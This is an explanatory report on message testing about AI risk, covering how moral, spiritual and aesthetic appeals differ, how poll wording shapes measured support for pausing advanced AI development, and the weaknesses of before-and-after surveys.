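# Message testing for AI risk: how moral, spiritual, aesthetic and other appeals affect support for a pause

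## What message testing is and what a pause would mean

Message testing is a set of methods for finding out how a message affects people. A researcher shows people a text, image or video and then measures what they believe, which policies they support or how they behave. Advertisers and political campaigns have done this for decades, and health agencies use similar methods to choose between warnings about smoking. Researchers who test messages about AI want to know whether an argument or story changes how dangerous people think AI is, and whether it makes them more willing to accept limits on it.

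A pause is a drastic limit on AI development, a temporary or conditional halt to building systems beyond some level of capability. Its supporters often argue from existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity. Some people support a pause for other reasons. They think that building such machines wrongs somebody, violates something sacred, or makes the world uglier. How much each of these arguments persuades an audience is an empirical question.

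In message testing, a *message* is the specific thing people see or hear, including its wording, order and speaker. *Framing* is one feature of a message. It presents an issue so that one consideration, such as jobs, duty, safety or faith, carries more weight in the audience's judgement. An *outcome* is whatever the researcher measures afterwards. To test a framing rather than a whole message, a researcher has to keep the rest of the message fixed. Suppose a bishop's sermon on human dignity wins more support for a pause than an engineer's briefing on loss of control. The framings differ, but so do the speakers, the facts and probably the length, so nobody could tell from the result alone which of these made the difference.

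### One request, four arguments

Here is an invented request: *Congress should stop companies from training AI systems more powerful than today's until an independent regulator finds that people can control them.* A campaigner could introduce it with any of these paragraphs.

- Safety: "The companies building these systems admit that they do not fully understand them. A system that can outwit its operators could slip out of their control, and we might not get a second try."
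- Moral: "Nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives without asking them. Executives who expose every family on Earth to this danger for profit are doing wrong, even if the gamble happens to pay off."
- Spiritual: "We did not create ourselves. We hold our place in creation as a gift and a trust, and to manufacture a mind meant to surpass the human person is to claim a power that was never ours."
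- Aesthetic: "A song that somebody fought with for a year, a chair with the marks of the plane still on it: we love these because a person made them. Machines are burying them in smooth, ugly imitation, and bigger machines will bury the rest."

Every safety argument has an implicit moral premise, that killing people is wrong. In the narrower sense, a moral appeal is about duty and wrongdoing: somebody is doing something they have no right to do, and the audience should object for that reason. A spiritual appeal is about the sacred and the place of humans in creation. It doesn't require a victim, because the offence is making AI at all. An aesthetic appeal is about beauty, ugliness and human craft, and it can move people who don't think anybody has sinned or broken a duty.

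One way to tell the four arguments apart is to imagine that the regulator finds the new systems fully controllable. That would answer the safety argument and much of the moral one, though a reader might still object that nobody asked the public. It would not answer the spiritual argument, nor the aesthetic one, since a controllable system can still produce millions of dreary songs.

Some of the arguments fit the invented pause better than others, which affects how to read the results. The pause ends once people can control the systems, but a reader convinced by the spiritual paragraph has reason to want a permanent ban. A reader convinced by the aesthetic paragraph may mostly care about image and music generators already on sale, which this pause would not affect. Both might tick "support" on a questionnaire, and the researcher would count both as supporters of a pause even though they want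 different things.

Real campaign messages mix different appeals more than the invented paragraphs do. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most or all cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects statements from people who signed. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called developing superintelligence unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". He made a safety appeal and a moral appeal without mentioning the sacred, so the type of appeal can't be inferred from the speaker's job. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of machines that imitate humans and turn people into "slop junkies", which is partly an aesthetic appeal and partly an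 accusation against the companies.

A politician can also change appeals without changing the policy. In September, the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by his office, Sanders argued mainly from loss of control, saying that it is irresponsible to let company leaders carry on when they admit that they do not fully understand the technology. In October he wrote a column for *The Atlantic* that drew on Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. According to a summary of the column by the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), Leo had warned against a view of the world that reduces the person to data, a cog or a commodity, and had insisted that nothing should ever replace or surpass humanity. Sanders sided with the pope against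 technology investors who hope that humans and machines will merge. Nobody randomly assigned readers to one argument or the other, so the example shows only that real campaigns use both.

### Three proposals for a pause

Survey questions about "a pause" have drawn on quite different proposals. The first to attract wide attention was the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In October 2025, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition. The third proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose terms The Standard described in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

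| | Open letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training, modifying or fine-tuning of advanced systems, and release of unreleased ones; all development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Advanced systems: until a new federal department has its staff and its safety rules. Superintelligence: permanently |
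| Who would act | AI companies, or governments if the companies did not | Not specified | The US government, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations |

The open letter called for a pause only on training models bigger than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other AI research could continue, that existing products could stay on the market, and that very few developers were able to train anything bigger. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to estimate how powerful the resulting system would be. It also acknowledged that the governance work it wanted would take longer than six months. The pause was meant to get rival companies to coordinate and to create the political will for the remaining work.

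Developers passed the reference point in the 2023 wording long ago. If a pollster repeated that wording today, respondents could reasonably take the question to mean either halting future work or withdrawing systems people already use.

The pause proposed in 2023 was also easier to defend because it was short. When critics objected that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was not long enough for that. Supporters of an open-ended halt cannot give this reply. Sanders and Casar would instead direct the United States to seek international agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such agreements, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause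 if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, a condition that a yes-or-no question about a pause cannot capture.

Even supporters of the October 2025 statement disagree about what it calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, called it a "moratorium". The statement sets no end date and gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition, which makes it a conditional pause, although the pause could last forever if the conditions were never met.

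The second of those conditions, public buy-in, makes the end of the prohibition depend partly on public opinion. A message that shifts opinion about superintelligence could therefore hasten or delay that end.

The bill is the most detailed of the three, and its definition of superintelligence changed after it was announced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, 3 September 2026, counted any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". By 23 September, when Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate, the definition in the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed humans "across most domains". Both versions also count any system capable of disempowering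 humanity. The earlier definition is looser, and critics could have argued that it covered some systems already in use. The temporary pause in the House version covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust each year. Casar stressed that most AI would continue, and spoke of medical breakthroughs.

In an early poll, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. It published the answers on 9 September, two weeks before the bill's introduction. The sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The public had only the announcement and a short summary, which defined superintelligence but gave no computing threshold for the pause, so respondents can hardly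 have weighed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a single figure, 68% in favour, for the temporary pause and the permanent ban together, so somebody who liked the pause but not the ban had no obvious way to say so.

"Pause" can also refer to things other than AI models. In March 2026, Sanders and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, the buildings that house the computers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). People oppose data centres for many local reasons, such as electricity bills and noise, so support for that bill is poor evidence of support for halting the development of more capable systems.

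### Perceived risk, concern, policy support and action

After defining the policy, a researcher still has to decide what to measure. Perceived risk is a factual judgement about how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. Concern is how much the possible harm troubles someone. Policy support is whether they would back a particular policy. Action is what they go on to do, such as signing a petition, giving money, calling a legislator's office or changing their vote.

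These often don't rise together, so a message that raises the first may not raise the rest. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the US House in Michigan, called for a pause because "even a 5% chance" of a catastrophe such as the release of a bioweapon is too much. One can hold that view while thinking that disaster will probably not happen. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, preferring something more measured. A message that raised Lawrence's estimate of the risk could hardly make him more supportive of a pause, and one that raised Steinhauser's might only strengthen his preference for another remedy.

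People often blur concern, trust and policy support in political arguments. Інше ТВ reported that Sanders, in his *Atlantic* column, cited figures showing that 91% of Americans think AI needs safeguards, 74% distrust the heads of AI companies and 73% fear that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. The first figure measures support for a very general policy, the second measures trust and the third is closest to concern, but none measures support for his bill.

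The word "persuasion" adds to the confusion because people use it for different outcomes. Yanni, asking on the Effective Altruism Forum who was testing public messages about AI safety, listed five things worth measuring: whether people remember a message and who it came from, whether it gets them to act, whether it improves their feelings about the topic or the organisation, whether it catches their attention, and what it brings to mind. These are sensible measures for an advertising campaign. But Yanni called getting people to act "persuasion", whereas many academic studies would use that word for a small shift on a scale of agreement, so two reports that a message "persuades" may be based on entirely different outcomes.

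Action is also hard to measure. Signing a letter is real behaviour, but it takes only a few seconds. The 2023 letter's page shows 31,810 signatures. The institute admitted that pranksters had added some people to the early list without their knowledge, and that some genuine signatories later hedged. Researchers often just ask people whether they *would* sign or donate, which measures intention rather than action.

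### Who runs the tests, and what they want

Academic researchers usually want to know why a message works and whether the effect would hold for other people and other wordings. So they simplify messages until only one feature varies, which can make the texts unlike anything a campaigner would send. They have a professional reason to report their methods in detail, but also a well-known temptation to publish only the effects they found.

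Advocacy groups want to know what to say next month, and they also want numbers for the press. Alongside the October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute released its own national poll, which found that 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is a different claim, because the other 95% would include people with no opinion, and people who reject unregulated development may still want superintelligence to be built under rules. The poll may have been sound, but a group with a cause has an incentive to choose the strongest available interpretation of its results, so it helps to read the question itself.

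Some groups have rules that prevent them from simply adopting whichever message scores highest in a test. The *Communication Strategy* of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, tells volunteers to cite experts, show fear and anger openly, and give people hope. It gives reasons for this advice, such as that seeing emotion gives others permission to feel it, and a message test could check each one. But it also tells volunteers to emphasise uncertainty, avoid spreading rumours, and not hide their worry as a tactic.

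Pollsters sell surveys to news organisations and campaigns, and need a reputation for accuracy. Their surveys usually measure opinion at one point in time, and sometimes include a few arguments read out to respondents. Communication consultancies sell advice to clients who want a quick ranking of slogans, speakers and images for a particular audience, and who care less about why some work better than others. The client normally decides whether anyone else sees the results, so published tests are likely to be skewed towards those that someone found useful to release.

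## Opinion polls: how many people support a pause, and how wording changes the count

Anyone planning a message test needs to know how many people already support a pause, because a message can win over only those who don't. If two-thirds of a population back a pause before hearing the message, even a perfect one could add no more than the remaining third, and some of that third will be firm opponents. Starting support in the United States is hard to pin down, since polls from 2026 put support for some kind of halt anywhere from 21% to 68%. A change in public opinion can't be the main reason for this spread, because the 21% figure and another of 63% come from the same two-day survey.

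### The 2023 baseline

In April 2023, a few weeks after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% were neutral and 4% were unsure. The 2,444 respondents came from Prolific, an online pool of people who take part in studies, and Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to adjust their answers to match the adult population.

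The polling company YouGov had recently asked a similar question in three wordings and found more support, 58% to 61%, with 19% to 23% opposed. One of its wordings mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities had worried about demand effects, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. It wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and added that others disagreed. It suggested that this more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. The counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because one of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition and still got 60% support. The two firms also drew on different pools of people.

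Few respondents in 2023 had strong feelings behind their answers. Rethink Priorities found that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in daily life, and it warned that polls on such an unfamiliar topic might be recording "pseudo-opinions", answers people give just because they were asked. A comparison of two polls suggests that such answers change easily. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm from it. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and with a finer scale of answers, and 48% expected more good than harm.

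### Three polls from September 2026

Within about two weeks of each other in September 2026, three pollsters asked Americans about halting or slowing AI. Sanders and Casar had just announced their bill, and a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that many of his colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone. Data for Progress asked about the bill, as Common Dreams reported. Public First, a London research firm, polled six countries for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American answers, and the Romanian news site Digi24 covered the other countries. YouGov did the third poll, for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

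| Pollster | People polled | The question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 US likely voters | Support or oppose a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First, for Politico | 2,064 US adults | AI is good enough now, so pause further development to reduce risks; or continue development for significant benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
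| YouGov, for CBS News | 2,051 US adults | How development should proceed, with slowing down and stopping as separate answers | Most want to slow down, very few want to stop |

The first two polls are 20 points apart on support but only 6 points apart on opposition. Most of the gap comes from people who took no side, who made up 22% of respondents in Politico's poll and about 7% in the other. This is probably due in part to who was polled. In Politico's poll, 16% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 13% of those who voted for Kamala Harris didn't know, so the share must have been well above 22% among everyone else. A survey of likely voters leaves out many of those people.

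But differences in who was polled can't explain all of the gap. In Politico's poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters chose the pause. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. These groups are not identical, but they overlap enough to suggest that the questions mattered too. Data for Progress asked people whether they supported a single proposal. Politico's respondents had to turn down "significant benefits" to choose the pause, and the pause option included a reason, that AI is already good enough. Someone who finds current AI unreliable but fears future AI would have had trouble choosing either answer.

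The same question drew similar answers abroad. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, with France, Spain and Canada in between, and 30% to 40% in each country wanted to continue. According to Інше ТВ, Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people per country on the same three days. Because the firm, the dates and the question (apart from translation) were the same, these results are easier to compare with each other than those of the American polls.

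CBS News offered people a slowdown as a middle option, and they chose it. This is consistent with Politico's 48% support for a pause. Some of the people who chose a pause over carrying on might have been just as happy with a slowdown, which Politico's question didn't offer.

### What the pollster offers instead of a pause

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternative offered. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). One policy would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is a conditional pause, although the institute's charts call it an outright ban. Respondents preferred this pause to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models to the pause by 66% to 21%.

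The institute interprets the first result as opposition to leaving AI unregulated more than as support for a ban. The second result supports that interpretation, but the wording favored the standards option. It said companies would have to build in guardrails that keep AI from evading human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. Respondents who believed this would work had little reason left to want a pause. Many supporters of a pause doubt that anyone yet knows how to build such guardrails, and the pause option might have drawn more support if the question had mentioned that doubt.

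The institute repeated the exercise with data centres, this time keeping the wording of the ban identical in both pairings. Asked about a local data centre, 57% chose a ban when the alternative was to have one with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative was one with guardrails. Both questions were in the same survey, so neither events nor a change of pollster can explain the 19-point drop.

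Some pollsters avoid the problem by asking about the speed of AI development instead of a policy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people a similar question in March, and 57% said too fast, while 15% weren't sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% said too fast, so the apparent rise between March and October may come entirely from how the two pollsters handled unsure respondents.

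In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters already preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Someone who says AI is moving too fast may want a pause, a safety law, or fewer chatbots in their email, and we can't determine which from a question about speed.

### Mentioning China

Mentioning China in a poll question doesn't clearly reduce support for caution, despite the objection that other countries would catch up during a pause. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. About 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. An Axios Harris poll that year, which didn't mention a rival, asked people to choose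 between getting AI right, even if progress is slower, and advancing rapidly despite possible errors. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports almost the same split, 77% to 23%. However, the wording of both questions favors the cautious answer, since few people will tell an interviewer that they are against being careful.

Opinion is more evenly divided when the question mentions a downside of slowing down. Politico asked people whether it was acceptable for their country to fall behind others for the sake of a safer approach. In Canada and the United Kingdom, 53% said it was, while almost half of Trump voters said that the United States must not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In a CBS News survey, most Americans wanted a slowdown but also wanted their country to develop AI faster than China. These answers conflict only if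 the slowdown applies to one country.

AP and NORC asked how important it was for the government to pursue various goals. About 8 in 10 adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. The answers give a rough order of priorities, but respondents could call every goal important and didn't have to choose between them.

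### Sponsors, and what respondents read first

Whoever pays for a poll usually has a say in its wording, its answer options and what respondents read beforehand. In *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute openly describes its work as educating policymakers and the public about the urgent need for oversight of AI, and mentions a sister organisation that builds support for a policy agenda. In its June survey, the option with required safeguards won all six pairings that included such an option. The margins may be accurate, but a sponsor with other aims would have paired different options. A technology company might have set mandatory standards against voluntary standards presented with a detailed list of their benefits, and a group like PauseAI might have set a pause against standards that companies write for themselves.

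Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute's poll of October 2025. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Before the policy questions, respondents read descriptions of "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI. The superhuman category, which amounts to superintelligence, included systems that improve themselves, and its description said many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. Respondents also read that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, and they rated lists of both, from curing diseases to human extinction.

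If the questionnaire ran in the same order as the published report, people gave their opinion of a pause only after going through all this material. The material is fairly balanced, but in that case the poll measured opinion after a briefing rather than the opinions people already held, which makes it closer to a message test without a control group.

The same report describes 64% of adults as "not bought in" on superhuman AI. This group includes people who think nobody should ever develop it (30% of adults) and people who think developers should go ahead only after confirming that it is safe and controllable. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette polled in late September 2026 opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". The difference between 64% and 58%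 doesn't show that resistance softened, because the first poll counted people who would allow superintelligence once it was proven safe as "not bought in", and some of them may not have counted as opponents in the second.

Some sponsors check for bias by asking respondents whether the survey seemed biased. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), the Institute for Family Studies argues that its survey wasn't biased against AI companies, since respondents, if anything, thought it leaned towards AI. This is weak evidence, because dozens of the written comments were hostile to AI, and people who hate a technology may well think an even-handed questionnaire leans towards it.

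### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with whatever a questioner proposes. Some people agree out of politeness, others because it takes less thought. This inflates support for any policy that the pollster presents as a statement to endorse. Asking people to choose between two policies reduces this effect, because there is no single proposal to agree with.

Acquiescence could explain a pattern in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. When the institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements, 82% to 86% agreed, but when it asked whether they supported or opposed single proposals for federal oversight, 59% to 71% supported them. One statement, which 82% agreed with, was that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is similar to the conditional pause, which 63% chose when the alternative was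 no regulation and 21% chose when the alternative was standards.

But the statements were also milder. A guaranteed off switch, which drew the 86%, requires nothing of ordinary voters and is hard to object to. Where two formats covered roughly the same policy, the results were similar. 65% supported a formal review of AI systems before release, and 68% chose a formal review, like the one for new drugs, over a lighter approach. If acquiescence were adding 15 or 20 points to every yes-or-no question, the first figure should have been clearly higher than the second.

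Rethink Priorities has better evidence on this point from Pulse, its large recurring survey of US adults. In early 2025, about 2,800 participants rated several statements about AI. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement that appeared to play down that danger, which looks like acquiescence. But Rethink Priorities reports that those who agreed with the statements about risk tended to reject one calling for faster AI development, which people who agreed with everything would have accepted. Acquiescence probably adds something to the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill, but it is unlikely to have produced the majority.

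### Party and age

In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between Democrats and Republicans in support for a pause, although Democrats were more supportive of a federal agency to regulate AI. It suggested that people may have thought of the pause as voluntary for companies. In 2026, the gap between the parties depended on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Data for Progress found a 9-point gap on the bill in early September, and Politico found a 14-point gap between Harris and Trump voters a few days later. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats told AP and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

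In date order, the 2026 polls appear to show a partisan divide opening up over one summer. Trump's dismissal of the warnings about AI as a hoax in September may well explain it. But the questions also changed, from a statement that almost nobody would reject to a direct choice about development, and we can't separate the two causes using these polls.

The polls disagree even more about age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73% of those 65 and over. AP and NORC found the reverse, with more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. So did an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). One possible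 reason is that the AI Policy Institute used opt-in web panels, whose members sign themselves up, and the young people who join may be unusually comfortable with technology. Fox News, which drew its sample at random from a voter file, also found younger voters more cautious. If so, a message test that recruits from an opt-in panel may start from the wrong baseline for young people.

### Why comparing polls is not an experiment

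Just under two-thirds of Americans supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute's poll of October 2025, and 48% did in Politico's poll of September 2026. The gap could reflect a fall in support over the year or the change in wording from "until safety is proven" to "good enough", but the polls also differed in sponsor, answer options, recruitment and what respondents were told beforehand. Two results are too few to separate the effects of so many differences.

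Polls sometimes seem to disagree only because their answers are grouped differently. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. But only 37% of Politico's respondents chose one of the top two answers, "almost certainly" or a significant risk, which is close to the 33% in the ABC News poll. Neither poll's figure measures how much people care. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) notes that only 6% of registered voters listed AI among their top two issues in June.

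Rethink Priorities repeats the same questions in its Pulse survey to measure change over time. The February to April 2025 wave, which surveyed about 5,600 adults, found more worry about AI than in 2023 but hardly more than in the summer of 2024. Most people still worried only a little (37%) or not at all (19%). Pulse had no question about a pause, so it can't show whether support for a pause rose along with worry.

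To measure the effect of wording, a pollster has to vary it within one survey and randomly assign respondents to each version. In Pulse, half of those who rated the statements about AI saw one that expressed concern about matters such as biased algorithms and privacy. The other half saw a version that contrasted these concerns with more speculative dangers. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the first version and 1.0 for the second. Apparently some people who cared about privacy didn't want to dismiss the speculative dangers. The difference is modest, but Rethink Priorities could attribute it to the wording because both halves came from the same survey at the same time.

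Pollsters can compare wordings within an ordinary poll. Politico could have asked half of its American respondents about a pause with an end date and the other half about a pause without one, at almost no extra cost. Until pollsters do this, anyone testing a message about a pause should take the baseline from their own control group, using their own question, rather than borrow 48% or 68% from another poll.

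## Before-and-after surveys of people shown warnings about AI

A before-and-after survey is the cheapest way to get a baseline. Researchers ask participants what they think about AI, show them an article, video or talk, and then repeat the questions. This avoids the main problem with comparing polls, since the same people answer the same questions both times. But without a control group, researchers can't separate the effect of the message from the effects of everything else that happened between the two answers, including taking the survey itself.

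### The Existential Risk Observatory's studies

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, began using this design in December 2022. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults, each of which showed participants one video or article. The videos came from Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and CNN, and the articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, *The Washington Post* and two Dutch newspapers. Before and after seeing the item, participants listed the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

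On average, 40% of participants either named AI for the first time or moved it up their list of things that could wipe out humanity, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The change in the lists is weak evidence that participants changed their minds, because someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity may write "AI" simply because it is fresh in their mind.

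The items also differed in too many ways to tell why some worked better than others. In a comment on the post, Geoffrey Miller suggested that the CNN video did well because it featured Stephen Hawking. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking and had unremarkable results, while most of the CNN video was an interview with the film-maker James Barrat.

In April 2023, the Observatory ran a second round in the United States. It asked whether AI laboratories should adopt the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter, and whether the government should impose it if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Each group saw one of seven items, from CNN, CNBC, *The Economist*, *Time* (two essays) and Fox News (an article and a video). The average answers were as follows, with "maybe" and "no" calculated by subtraction.

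| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: before | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| Laboratories should pause: after | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Government should impose a pause: before | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| Government should impose a pause: after | 35% | 34% | 31% |

The Observatory emphasised the total of yes and maybe, which rose from 61% to 73% for the laboratory pause, but "maybe" is hardly support. Rethink Priorities' estimate of support that month, from the same online pool, was 51%, about twice the 24% who said yes in the Observatory's survey. The "maybe" option probably explains much of that gap. Campaigners can easily overlook this distinction. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* cites the Observatory for a rise in American support for a government-mandated pause from 56% to 66%. The 56% matches the yes-or-maybe figure from April 2023, when only 22% said yes.

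The share of people answering yes to the laboratory pause fell after they saw a Fox News item. The Observatory didn't specify whether the item was the article about an AI "godfather" who found human extinction conceivable or the video about the White House's response to concerns over AI. In a group of 50, each person accounts for 2 percentage points, so a few people changing their answers may explain the fall.

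The Observatory suspected that items from some outlets worked better because people trusted those outlets more. Between 55% and 62% of the people who saw a Fox News item had some trust in the channel, compared with more than 80% for CNN, CNBC, *The Economist* and *Time*. The content of the items could explain the difference just as well. The CNN and CNBC groups, which had just watched the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argue for a pause, ended with the most yes answers, 54% each. Both Fox News groups became more concerned about AI, by 0.9 and 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, even though support for a pause fell in one of them.

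Peter Wildeford warned in a comment that participants from the online pool Prolific are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Asked about its small samples, the Observatory replied that they are large enough to detect large changes. That is a fair answer about chance variation, but a larger sample, even a perfectly representative one, would not have stopped participants from guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

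### Demand effects

Participants could easily guess the purpose of the survey, because they answered questions about AI and extinction, saw a warning that AI could cause extinction, and then answered the same questions again. Someone who wanted to be helpful, or to show that they had been paying attention, might have raised their answer without changing their mind. This demand effect needn't involve conscious dishonesty. Few people have a firm figure in mind for the chance of human extinction, so a hint about the expected direction may be enough to shift their answer.

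There is good evidence that demand effects are smaller than one might fear. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five types of experiment with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers hoped to find. This didn't alter the results. Even participants who were paid to give the hoped-for answers didn't consistently do so.

One possible reason, raised in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), is that people taking online surveys don't pay enough attention to give the answers they think researchers want. That would also be a problem for message testing, because these people wouldn't take in the message either.

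The result may also not carry over fully to before-and-after surveys. In many randomised experiments, participants see one version of a message and don't know what the other participants saw. In a before-and-after survey, everyone can tell from the repeated question which answer the researcher expects to change. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with this problem, but they are referring to the designs used in experimental economics.

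*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes a 2021 study in which Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that asking people their views beforehand made randomised experiments more precise without biasing them. In those experiments a control group also answers twice, so any effect of the first question applies to both groups. Without a control group, asking beforehand could bias the results in either direction. For example, some participants will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide real persuasion.

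### Asking people whether they changed

In a 2025 pilot that Noah Wilson describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. They then answered two questions, on whether the reading had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for federal regulation. Wilson did not ask about their views beforehand. After reading, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and 81% said they were more supportive of regulation. Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the questions and the payment details. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family, who may have been especially inclined to give the answers he hoped for.

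Asking people how much their views have changed can be unreliable. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters meant that they supported him anyway. People often answer a question about change by expressing how strongly they hold a view.

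Graham and Coppock compared such self-reports with randomised experiments on the same information. The self-reports showed change in the opposite direction from the experiments in 12 of 20 comparisons, a count repeated in the *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*. Asking people for their present view, and then what they would have answered if they hadn't known the information, gave the wrong direction in 3 of 20. People can misjudge that hypothetical answer too, but the choice of question can make a large difference. In an experiment about a new COVID variant, reported in SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change*, 39% of those asked directly said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% of those asked the two-part question.

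Many of Wilson's participants probably already favoured regulating AI, as most Americans do, and "much more supportive" was the strongest answer they could give. The scale also had three degrees of "more" and only one of "less". So the 79% and 81% are poor estimates of how many people the texts persuaded.

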